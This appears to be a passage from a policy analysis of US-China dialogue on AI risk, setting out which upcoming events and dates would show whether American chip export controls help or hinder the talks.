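The most useful missing fact is what happened to the November round of talks. If Chinese officials postponed it after 16 November and gave the remote-access rule as their reason, that would be direct evidence that controls damage talks on AI risk. If they held it as planned and sent specialists from the agencies that test models, distrust would be hard to defend as an explanation. The two presidents are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, where both governments could say what happened.

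Two dates in early 2027 will help distinguish between the other explanations. The trade truce expires on 10 January. If it lapses and the AI dialogue continues, the dialogue no longer depends on trade. Foreign data centres with large Chinese customers must have American licences by 17 February. If Beijing offered to share safety test results in exchange for those licences, that would be the first clear sign that the controls give Washington leverage over Beijing on AI risk. If Washington proposed the exchange and Beijing refused, that leverage would look weaker than it does now.

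Chinese records of the decision to seek talks would be better evidence than any of this, because they would show whether officials proposed a dialogue before or after 7 April 2026 and whether their reasons included chips. Those records are unlikely to become public soon. Without them, foreign governments could watch which agency answers the incident channel in Beijing. A technical agency with the power to inspect Chinese laboratories could make the channel work as a warning system. If MOFCOM answers, the same ministry will handle both AI incidents and retaliation against chip controls.
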